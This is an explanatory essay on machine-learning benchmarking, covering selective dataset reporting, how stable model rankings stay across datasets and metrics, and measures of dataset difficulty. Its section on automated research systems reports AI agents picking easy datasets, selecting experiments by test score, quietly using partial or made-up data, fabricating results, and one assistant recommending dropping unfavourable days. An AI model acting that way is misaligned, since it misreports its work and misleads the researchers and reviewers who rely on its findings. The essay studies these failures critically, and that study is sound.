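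Requiring the advocate to report more datasets may not help. Suppose the differences between the two methods are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. An average over n datasets counts as significant if it exceeds 1.645/√n, which is 0.52 for ten datasets. An advocate who tests 30 and reports the best ten can expect an average of about 1.1, far above the threshold. For the best 100 of 300, the expected average is still about 1.1, but the threshold is only 0.16. Komiyama and Maehara prove that false claims get easier as the number of reported datasets grows, whenever the advocate can leave out more than half of those tested. Roque and colleagues' finding that six datasets are safer than three is compatible with this, because their pool had only 13 datasets, so reporting six leaves fewer to omit.

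Komiyama and Maehara then tried it on real data. On 66 classification datasets, gradient-boosted trees were clearly better on average than logistic regression, a much simpler method. By reporting only the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, they could make it appear better, with a p-value of about 0.003.

As a defence, they propose that an inspector draw some datasets at random after publication and check whether the new method's advantage is smaller on them. With five random datasets, the inspector caught the biased selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. This was an extreme case, and a subtler bias would take more datasets to detect. The alternative is a stricter threshold that allows for selection, but setting it requires knowing how many datasets the advocate tried, and it rejects many real improvements. The main drawback of inspection is that somebody has to do the work for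 little credit.

### Automated research systems

Language-model agents can now run experiments and write papers by themselves, so trying another dataset or metric takes very little effort. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for the habits described above. They invented a task neither system could have seen, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and made 20 datasets for it, from very easy to very hard. Each system had to pick four. The datasets had random names, so the only clue to their difficulty was a list of the best earlier scores, which they showed in some runs and withheld in others.

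The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18.0 per cent of the time without the earlier scores and 47.1 per cent with them. It may have been looking for datasets on which it was easy to score well, or it may have taken a high score as a sign of a good dataset. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty. In 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, which is a poor way to choose a benchmark, although it favours no particular method.

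Both systems also selected results after the fact, scoring their own experiments to decide which one to write up. Luo and colleagues took five experiments ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores. Both systems tended to prefer the experiments with high test scores, even when the training and validation scores were poor. This is the same error as picking a seed by its test score, but it is built into the software and happens in every project.

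They found no sign that either system deliberately reported only the more favourable of two metrics. But both sometimes ran experiments on a fraction of the data, or on data they had made up, without mentioning it in the paper. Such shortcuts are hard to detect from the paper alone. An automated auditor that read only the finished papers correctly judged whether they had a fault 51 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time.

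Those systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer agents is mixed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their biggest problem was weak experimental rigour, which included failing to report experiments faithfully and sometimes fabricating results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which a review of the logs and code found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 people asked had expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate the results, but the agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are a small sample, and some collaborators thought the agents had settled on negative results too early.

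People can also ask an agent to do the selecting. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for tests that compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Some experimenters asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to exclude an inconvenient date, and they occasionally succeeded. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days. The assistant's team now checks finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

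## When rankings survive a change of setup

The recipe, the split, the metric and the choice of datasets can all reorder models, but Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that rankings still have value outside the benchmark that produced them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that previews his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts the usual complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks" because models tend to finish in the same order on very different datasets, even though their scores change.

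### New photographs, similar order

The older evidence comes from new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested existing trained models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new scores well:

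new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A one-point lead on the old test photographs became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ones. The best models lost slightly less accuracy than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if their lead had come from years of tuning on the old test set.

The scores themselves depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues selected the photographs. Crowd workers marked the images that matched each label, and the team built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. On the images that workers marked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. On images that workers marked about as often as the originals, it was 11.8 points lower. The gap between these two sets is about as large as the range of scores among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few similar models.

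Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how the order could survive such changes, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the normal probability function. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy is:

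accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set changes m and σ, but the classifier with the higher skill stays ahead. For example, when σ is 1 and m is 0, classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 85.6 and 76.0 per cent. When m rises to 0.5, they score 76.0 and 63.8 per cent, so the better classifier loses less accuracy. The formula has no interaction term, because every image that is harder for one classifier is harder for all of them.

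The order was less stable near the top. On the new ImageNet photographs, PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first. They had scored 82.9 and 82.5 per cent on the original photographs, and both scored 72.2 on the new ones. DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which also had close scores when trained with ResNet-50's recipe, changed places on the new photographs too.

### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues reused trained models and imitated the original photographs, so their results don't show whether the same architectures would have won if researchers had spent the 2010s working on a different dataset. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested this with a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but differs in most other ways. None of its classes appear in ImageNet. A program chose the images from a web collection by comparing captions with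 dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 per cent of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), on ImageNot from random starting weights. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 362,880. Accuracies fell from 57–85 per cent on ImageNet to about 40–60 per cent on ImageNot, but the best architecture still scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet. Across all nine, gains relative to AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

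Wrong labels could lower the scores this much without changing the order. If 30 per cent of the test labels are wrong at random, a model can score only on the other 70 per cent, apart from a few chance matches, so accuracies of 85 and 57 per cent become about 60 and 40. Hardt's group has also proved that noisy labels need not prevent reliable rankings, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. But the same random errors would shrink a one-point lead to 0.7 points, which takes more test images to detect. Errors that favour one architecture could change the order.

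Salaudeen and Hardt knew the ImageNet ranking, so they could have kept tuning until each model reached its expected rank. To guard against this, they gave every model the same number of tuning runs and widened the search only if some model failed to train.

However, each architecture started from its own published training recipe. ResNet-152's recipe specified 90 passes through the data, while ConvNeXt's specified 600 and also blended training images together. In Wightman and colleagues' tests, a better recipe alone raised ResNet-50's score by almost four points, so recipes probably account for part of the gap between the older and newer models. ImageNot is therefore good evidence that an architecture and its recipe, taken together, keep their rank on new data, but much weaker evidence of how the architectures would rank if they swapped recipes.

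The ranking was also less certain among similar models. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 three times, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. When they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook the leader, EfficientNet, on both ImageNet and ImageNot. They also note that in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, rankings on small datasets such as Caltech-101 didn't cleanly match those on ImageNet, although the accuracies were strongly correlated.

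Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings are largely consistent across three ways of measuring accuracy, though finer comparisons are more sensitive to the metric.

### How large a lead has to be

The additive model of architecture effects, recipe effects, interaction and noise can explain both the stable order and the reshuffling at the top. Suppose A leads B by d points on average over many setups. In any one setup, interaction and noise shift that lead by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation u. The chance that B leads in a new setup is Φ(−d/u).

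| A's average lead, when u is 1 point | Chance that a new setup puts B ahead |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

For a whole group of architectures, the stability of the ranking depends on how different they are. Let v be the standard deviation of their average scores, and w the standard deviation that interaction and noise add to each score. The correlation between their scores in two independent setups is then:

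v² / (v² + w²)

When w is 1 point, the correlation is 0.98 if v is 8 points but 0.2 if v is 0.5. Nine milestones from a decade of research resemble the first case. The top rows of a typical results table resemble the second, because a team that claims a new best model usually compares it with the strongest recent ones. A ranking can therefore be very reliable for models from across a field's history but a poor guide to which of this year's models is best.

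### Equal preparation for language models

Language models are harder to rank consistently because developers train them on different data, which they often keep secret. A model trained on many quiz questions may do well on a quiz benchmark even if it is weaker in general. Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares this interaction between model and benchmark to an exam on material that only some students have studied.

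In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to reduce this interaction by preparing every model the same way. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training questions at three learning rates, kept each model's checkpoint with the best validation score, and ran it on the test questions.

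They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. If there are no ties:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite orders

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 afterwards. On average, two benchmarks therefore ranked roughly 24 per cent of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12 per cent afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

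This supports comparing models after equal preparation, but not trusting the rankings of untouched models, which often disagreed even on similar skills. Rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks, for example, had a tau of 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after. Someone who plans to use a model as released still needs the untouched comparison, but shouldn't expect its ranking to carry over to other tasks.

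For models without instruction training, rankings by prediction error on ordinary text before any fine-tuning already agreed with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. This counts against the idea that identical fine-tuning created the agreement by making the models more alike.

The additive model predicts this rise in agreement when an interaction shrinks. But the models also differed in size, and the largest had 200 times as many weights as the smallest. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 70 per cent, and models pretrained with more compute scored higher on it. All six model families are Transformers, so the experiment is mainly evidence about size and training, and only indirectly about architecture. The team also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the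 models failing to improve. Including them might have lowered the agreement.

Hardt doesn't extend his claim to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. He notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models. Adding iPatch similarly rearranged the forecasting models' mean ranks.

### What a 94 per cent share measures

Li's 10,469 automated experiments on dashcam video, in which architecture explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores, also seem to suggest that rankings should be stable. The calculation is:

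share = variance between architectures / (variance between architectures + variance within them)

Both variances depend on which architectures and hyperparameters the experimenter includes. Suppose two architectures average 80 and 78, and each one's scores vary across hyperparameters with a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance is 1 between architectures and 4 within them, so architecture explains 20 per cent of the total. Adding a third architecture that averages 50 raises that share to 98 per cent, although the first two still have the same scores. With only the first two architectures, a narrower hyperparameter search that reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the share to 80 per cent.

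Li's figure depends on similar choices. It comes from 838 runs made after several software faults were fixed, and covers 12 combinations of a pretrained feature extractor and an encoder, which processes the sequence of video frames. AI agents chose most of the experiments and concentrated on promising combinations, so some groups of runs were much larger than others. When Li took ten runs from each of 11 groups, the share fell to 50 per cent.

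Among 2,039 runs that all used the best extractor, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 per cent. The encoders included attention and recurrent designs, the kind of alternatives architecture papers usually compare. The 94 per cent therefore mostly reflects the choice of extractor and gives little reason to expect a stable ranking of encoders.

Even the ranking of extractors changed on a second collision dataset. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, had been far ahead of the still-image extractors on the first dataset, but SigLIP 2, a still-image extractor, had the highest average on the second. This suggests that extractors can change places even when their scores are far apart. A large lead on one dataset can come from an interaction between the extractor and that dataset, which results from that dataset alone can't reveal. However, the second experiment had only 31 runs, so its ranking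 is uncertain.

### Forecasting rankings that change within weeks

In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a live benchmark in which models forecast values that nobody has observed yet, such as air quality or river flow over the coming hours. They compared eight pretrained forecasting models with four classical methods. Over four consecutive weeks in mid-2026, the lead alternated among four of the pretrained models: Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS.

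Such changes are to be expected among close rivals, and Brigato and colleagues also found no consistent winner in forecasting. Pretrained models ranked above classical methods more consistently. In a separate set of results covering a month and ten datasets, all eight pretrained models had better average ranks on percentage error than all four classical methods. There was one exception on each of two other metrics.

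Changing the metric moved some models too far in the rankings to be explained by models with similar scores swapping places. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank of all 12 methods on root mean squared error but only the ninth best on CRPS, which also scores the uncertainty a model attaches to its forecast. Toto-1.0 went from last on root mean squared error to second on CRPS. A model that predicts the central value well may be poor at estimating its own uncertainty.

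Wen and colleagues also compared the month's live CRPS ranking with three fixed benchmarks. All three benchmarks ranked Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, but the live ranking put Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 near the bottom. They take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks don't show how models cope with changing data. But each of these three models led the weekly CRPS rankings in at least one week, so the live results don't consistently contradict the fixed ones.

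Rankings were even less stable in the M5 competition, in which hundreds of methods forecast retail sales. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues ranked the top 50 entries separately on the first and last 14 days of the test period (*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, 2021). On the official error measure, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.14, so entries that ranked high in the first 14 days did not tend to rank high in the last 14.

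The competition's 42,840 series formed 12 levels, from 30,490 individual series at the bottom to a single series for total sales at the top. The official measure gave each level the same weight, so total sales counted as much as all the individual series together, and luck on a few large series could affect the ranking. On the bottom level alone, the same error measure gave a correlation of 0.74 between the two fortnights.

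Entrants also had to forecast the later fortnight from further ahead, so methods that were good at short-range forecasting could have fallen behind. The longer range can't easily explain the whole result, because it would have affected the bottom level too.

The selection of entries probably lowered the correlation as well. The 50 entries were chosen for having the lowest error over both fortnights combined. Among entries with nearly the same combined error, any that did unusually well in the first fortnight must have done worse in the second. The correlation of −0.14 is therefore a poor guide to how stable a ranking of all the entrants would be, but it is still a good reason not to read much into small differences in rank among the leaders. Hewamalage and colleagues expect broader conclusions, such as the effectiveness of methods based on decision trees, to hold.

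## Measuring a dataset without ranking models on it

Rankings that agree across several datasets are reassuring, but the datasets could still share a fault, and raw scores are a poor way to find it. Two models tested on the same dataset get the same questions and the same wrong labels, so the effects of these largely cancel out when we compare the models, but they don't when we compare one model's scores on two datasets. If a model scores 90 on one dataset and 60 on another, the second may have a harder task, worse labels or fewer training examples, or it may not suit that model.

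### Difficulty, quality and discriminating power

A dataset's difficulty is how hard its labels are to predict. Its quality is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to test. Its discriminating power is how clearly it separates models that differ in that ability.

Wrong labels can make a dataset harder and worse at the same time. Suppose three models sort photographs of cats and dogs with true accuracies of 100, 90 and 80 per cent, and an annotator flips 30 per cent of the test labels at random. Each model gets credit for 70 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its mistakes, so the scores become 70, 66 and 62. The dataset looks harder only because of the wrong labels, and the gaps between the models have shrunk from 10 points to 4.

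Other faults don't change how difficult a dataset is. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular set of German bank records used to predict bad credit risks. Its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. For example, it said that 2 in the housing column meant owners, when it meant tenants. A classifier that treats the codes as arbitrary categories gets the same accuracy either way, so the mistake would not show up in any benchmark score.

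*SSP-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It requires a benchmark to be valid, to separate models, and to rank them consistently when its questions are regenerated. It argues that meeting one of these requirements cannot make up for failing another. It measures difficulty separately, as the share of models that fail a question.

Some formulas blur these properties. *Benchmark^2* (2026) scores discriminating power as:

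(standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

If every pair is more than 2 points apart and the standard deviation is 5 points, a benchmark with a mean score of 80 is rated 0.06, while a harder one with a mean of 20 is rated 0.25, four times as high for the same spread.

Harder questions often separate models better. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that ranking translation models on difficult texts came closer to their ranking on the whole collection than ranking them on random texts did. *DatBench* (2026) reworked tests for models that answer questions about images, removing flawed questions and those that models could answer without the image. It then selected the questions that best separated the models. Scores on general questions had ranged from 65 to 80 per cent and now ranged from 10 to 65,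 although selecting questions this way guarantees some widening of the range.

Questions that every model fails don't help distinguish between models, so a benchmark's mix of difficulties matters too. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that they often had a different mix from the one they were meant to represent, and often had few or no questions at some levels of difficulty. Two models whose differences show only at a missing level would get about the same score.

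Most of these methods rely on model scores. They become circular if the scores come from the architectures being compared, because anyone could pick the questions on which architecture A happens to beat architecture B.

### Measures computed from the data

*Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) traces difficulty to three sources. Classes can be ambiguous, like the letter l and the numeral 1, which have the same shape in many fonts. The boundary between classes can be complicated, as on a checkerboard. There may also be too few examples to show where the boundary lies, which can make a problem look simpler or more complicated than it is.

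Ho and Basu had proposed a set of measures in 2002 that need only the labelled training data. One is the Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between two classes with the spread inside them. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², it is:

f = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If a feature has means of 2 and 5 in the two classes and variances of 1 and 2, its ratio is (5 − 2)²/(1 + 2) = 3. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, a cut-off at about 3.4 would classify roughly 90 per cent of examples correctly. The dataset's score is the highest ratio of any feature, so a high score means that one feature is nearly enough to separate the classes.

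*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) uses a different ratio and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with difficulty. In the same example, with classes of equal size, this ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.4. Published values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

The Fisher ratio fails when class averages are uninformative. If one class forms a ring around the other, both have the same mean and the ratio is zero, although a circle would separate them perfectly.

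Another measure is the share of points on a class boundary. The program connects all the points with the shortest possible network, ignoring their classes, and counts the points linked to a point of the other class. For example, suppose six points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, with the first three in class A and the rest in class B. Only the link between 3 and 5 crosses the boundary, so the share is 2/6. If someone mislabels the point at 2 as B, the share doubles to 4/6. Lorena and colleagues warn that label errors make a dataset look more complex on this measure.

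Combining measures helps to distinguish a hard task from a noisy one. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) checks its software on two artificial problems, a checkerboard and data with random labels. No straight line comes close to separating the checkerboard's two colours, but nearly every point's nearest neighbour has the same colour and few points lie on a boundary. With random labels, a straight line also separates the classes poorly, but nearest neighbours often have different labels and many points lie on a boundary. The measures distinguish the two problems only when each square contains plenty of points, since a sparse checkerboard looks random.

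Ho tested 12 measures on 844 two-class problems from public datasets and 100 problems with random labels. A straight boundary could separate the classes in 452 of the public problems. On several measures, these separable problems fell near one end of the scale and the random ones near the other. No single measure completely distinguished the separable, non-separable and random problems, but pairs of measures did better.

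Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary, which may be far smaller than the number of features. A common estimate counts the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. This overestimates the dimension of curved data. For example, points around a circle vary along a single curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one, but the estimate is two. When the dimension is high and there are few examples, points have no close neighbours, which should hurt methods that rely on them.

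### Checking labels and copies

The most direct way to check a dataset's labels is to have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If 5 per cent of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Experts find more errors per hour if they check only the examples whose label differs from a trained model's prediction. But corrections made this way favour that model, because they restore points it lost to wrong labels and leave in place the wrong labels that match its predictions. A team comparing architectures should check random samples, or flag examples with models that are not in the comparison.

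Relabelling also assumes that there is one right answer. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet's labels came largely from asking workers whether a given object was present. In a photograph with several objects, the official label could therefore be something in the background, and a model that named the main object would be marked wrong.

Duplicate checks find examples that appear in both the training and test sets, either exactly or with small changes. Suppose 10 per cent of the test set has copies in the training set. Model A has memorised its training data and gets 80 per cent of new examples right, so it scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. Model B has memorised nothing and gets 81 per cent of new examples right, so it scores 81 and ranks below A. Copies also distort the geometric measures, because an example's nearest neighbour may be its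 duplicate.

A related problem is that papers may use different versions of the same dataset. Longjohn and colleagues describe three widely used versions of the Iris dataset of flower measurements. One has errors in the 35th and 38th flowers, and another gives the 90th flower a petal length of 5 instead of 4. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even though the versions would be about equally hard for a model.

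### How well the measures predict performance

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested such measures on 216 real datasets. They used nine regression methods, which predict a number, and seven classification methods, which here chose between two classes. They tuned every method on every dataset, then trained another model to predict the methods' average score on a dataset from its measures.

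The measures explained 64 per cent of the variation in average scores on the 137 regression datasets but only 28 per cent on the 79 classification datasets. In regression, they also helped predict by how much one method would beat another, except when the two were very similar. In classification, they rarely did better than guessing the average gap between the two methods.

In classification, when a single feature separated the classes well, logistic regression did better relative to the other methods and ordinary decision trees did worse. In regression, high dimension and sparse data hurt nearest-neighbour methods badly but had little effect on linear ones. Dimension contributed little to predicting a dataset's overall difficulty, so it was more useful for choosing a method.

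The study covers only interpretable methods, such as small trees and equations, so the results may not carry over to deep networks. It also had fewer datasets for classification. Even so, a low complexity score is a weak reason to expect one classifier to beat another.

*Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a model's training history to score how difficult each example is. On two-class datasets, the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.75 to 0.96 with the model's errors on new examples, higher than the correlations for class overlap or disagreement between neighbours. But the scores measure difficulty for that model, and different examples could be difficult for another architecture.

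### Usable information

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced, makes the dependence on a model explicit. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply it to compare datasets. The user first chooses a family of models V, such as every classifier that fine-tuning BERT could produce. The information that V can use from inputs X to predict labels Y is:

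I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any model in the family can achieve without the input, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. H_V(Y | X) is the same quantity when the model is given the input. In practice, researchers train one model on the real inputs and another on blank ones, then compare them on held-out examples.

Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset are positive. Without the text of the reviews, the best a model can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit per review. If a model in the family can use the text to give the right label a probability of 1 every time, the loss falls to 0, and the dataset contains 1 bit of usable information per review. If the reviews were encrypted with a code that no model in the family could break, the usable information would drop to 0, although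 the reviews would still determine the labels just as fully.

The measure cannot separate a dataset's difficulty from the quality of its labels. If 11 per cent of the labels in the original reviews are flipped at random, even a perfect reader can extract only 0.5 bits of information. A weaker model family might also extract 0.5 bits from clean labels, because some of the reviews are too subtle for it.

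Ethayarajh and colleagues score each example by how much the input helps a model predict the listed label. They take −log₂ of the label's probability without the input and subtract the same quantity with the input. If the probability is 0.5 without a review and 0.1 with it, the score is 1 − 3.3 = −2.3 bits, so reading the review made the prediction worse. They found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in SNLI, a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, and in the grammar dataset CoLA had wrong labels.

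In a hate-speech dataset, about 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use. A model can therefore do well on that dataset while missing subtler abuse.

Estimates of which SNLI examples were hard correlated strongly across models, at above 0.80, but the correlations on CoLA were only 0.40 to 0.65. Training also affects the estimates. After ten passes through SNLI, the estimated information had fallen for all four models tested, although their accuracy had dropped only slightly. The probabilities they gave to correct answers had fallen before their predictions became wrong. A badly trained model therefore makes a dataset look harder than it is for that model's family.

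### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, and estimates the properties of each question from the answers of many test-takers. Its usual two-parameter form is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The formula resembles the skill-and-difficulty model that Recht and colleagues used for photographs, but adds a separate slope for each question. The table compares two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5.

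| Question | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| a = 2, b = −3 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points |

A question with a high *a* is useful only if its difficulty is close to the models' abilities. A negative *a* means stronger models fail the question more often than weaker ones, which is a good reason to check the label.

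The estimates depend on which models supplied the answers. The formula also assigns each model a single ability score, so if recurrent models are better at some questions and Transformers at others, it may treat that difference as noise and rate the most informative questions as poor.

### Can a measure be free of models?

Some checks are nearly independent of models. Finding exact duplicates or noticing that a code table is wrong doesn't require a learning algorithm. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) separates signals that come from people from those that come from models. One human signal is annotator disagreement. If ten annotators split five to five between two labels, the disagreement is 1 bit, and if they are unanimous it is 0. But different examples can be hard for people and for models.

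The geometric measures still depend partly on models. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) classes them as properties of the data because calculating them doesn't involve the model under study, but notes that the calculation often uses standard methods such as nearest neighbours. In Ho's study, the share of boundary points had a correlation of 0.96 with the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Two of the three most useful measures in Billa and colleagues' regression results were the errors of a linear model and a nearest-neighbour model. Some researchers openly describe a dataset by how well a few simple, fast learners do on it, which *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) calls landmarking.

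No single number can measure a dataset's difficulty for every architecture. For example, shuffling the pixels of every photograph in a dataset in the same way would leave all the distances between images unchanged, and so also the Fisher ratio and the boundary share. A fully connected network would learn the shuffled images about as well as the originals, because nothing in its architecture depends on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would have much more difficulty with them, because it combines neighbouring pixels.

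Difficulty and usefulness therefore always depend on some learner. A realistic goal is a measure that does not depend on the architectures being compared. For this reason, Ho wanted measures that depended less on the choice of classifier, and she warned that even a simple classifier's error rate can mislead. The linear and nearest-neighbour error rates in her study had a correlation of only 0.67, so it is sensible to report both. If a dataset is hard for two very different reference learners, its difficulty is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

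### When the data choose the winner

In forecasting, a measurable property of the data can favour one kind of architecture. Many datasets record several series at once, called channels, such as the temperature and humidity at a weather station. A channel-independent model predicts each channel from its own past, while a channel-dependent model also uses the other channels.

*Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) builds both versions of four models and tests them on seven standard datasets and six simulations of chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which equations link the channels. It tunes the input length along with the other hyperparameters and averages the results over five seeds. The table shows the number of datasets on which each version had the lower error.

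| Model | Standard datasets: independent–dependent | Simulations: independent–dependent |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6–1 | 4–2 |
| TSMixer | 7–0 | 0–6 |
| Crossformer | 4–3 | 0–6 |
| TimeMixer | 4–3 | 2–4 |
| All four | 21–7 | 6–18 |

The architecture with the best average rank also changed, from channel-independent PatchTST on the standard datasets to channel-dependent Crossformer on the simulations. The linear model DLinear was competitive on the standard datasets but came last on five of the six simulations.

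To measure the links without training any of these models, Abdelmalak and colleagues used a test called Granger causality. It fits one linear formula that predicts a channel from its own past and another that adds the past of a second channel. It then compares their squared errors:

F = ((error without − error with) / number of added terms) / (error with / remaining degrees of freedom)

If the second channel adds nothing, F is about 1 on average. If its 10 added terms reduce the squared error from 100 to 80, with 500 degrees of freedom, F is (20 / 10) / (80 / 500) = 12.5. With 96 past values, the average F was 1.4 on the standard datasets and 88.5 on the simulations.

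This supports the explanation that channel-independent models lead on the standard datasets largely because the channels in those datasets add little to each other's forecasts. It also fits Moretti and colleagues' finding that removing iTransformer's links between series barely changed its error on three of four datasets.

But the simulations differ from the standard datasets in other ways, such as being chaotic, and the team chose them partly for their strong links. Even with those strong links, the channel-dependent version of PatchTST did not win. A cleaner test would weaken the links within a single dataset and keep everything else the same. The count for the standard datasets also includes three comparisons on Traffic that one version lost because it ran out of memory.

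Weak links between channels may also be normal. Abdelmalak and colleagues checked 40 more datasets from a large forecasting archive, and only six had an F above 10. The standard datasets may therefore represent many real forecasting problems quite well but be a poor test of whether an architecture can use these links.

Brigato and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared PatchTST, which treats channels separately, with iTransformer, which combines them, on all 14 of their datasets. Neither model did consistently better as the channels became more similar. They measured similarity by how much of the variation a few principal components explain, which is different from how much the channels help predict each other. Two identical channels are as similar as possible, but the second adds nothing to a forecast of the first. Their mostly real-world datasets may also have lacked the very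 strong links between channels found in the simulations. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't support a simple rule for choosing a model from a dataset's features.

*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that the nine datasets most common in long-term forecasting are dominated by seasonality, meaning patterns that repeat every day, week or year. A model can remove the repeating part and then needs to learn only a simple trend. The paper cites SparseTSF, which does this with fewer than 1,000 parameters and performs competitively. Classical statistical methods can also do well on such data, but papers on deep networks often leave them out, so readers can't tell how much the networks' extra complexity improves the forecasts.

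Suppose a daily cycle accounts for 90 per cent of a series' variance. Two models learn the cycle perfectly, and one explains 30 per cent of the remaining variance while the other explains 20 per cent. Their errors are 7 and 8 per cent of the total variance, so both look excellent, but most of their success comes from the daily cycle, which a very simple method could have reproduced.

Saqur and colleagues want every paper on deep forecasting models to include classical baselines, and benchmarks to add series with sudden breaks and changing volatility. The case for baselines is strong whatever the data look like. The claim that seasonality determines which kind of model wins is less certain. Brigato and colleagues compared DLinear with PatchTST on one dataset with a clear repeating pattern and one without, and PatchTST won on both. Their comparison covers only two datasets and one simple model,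 DLinear.

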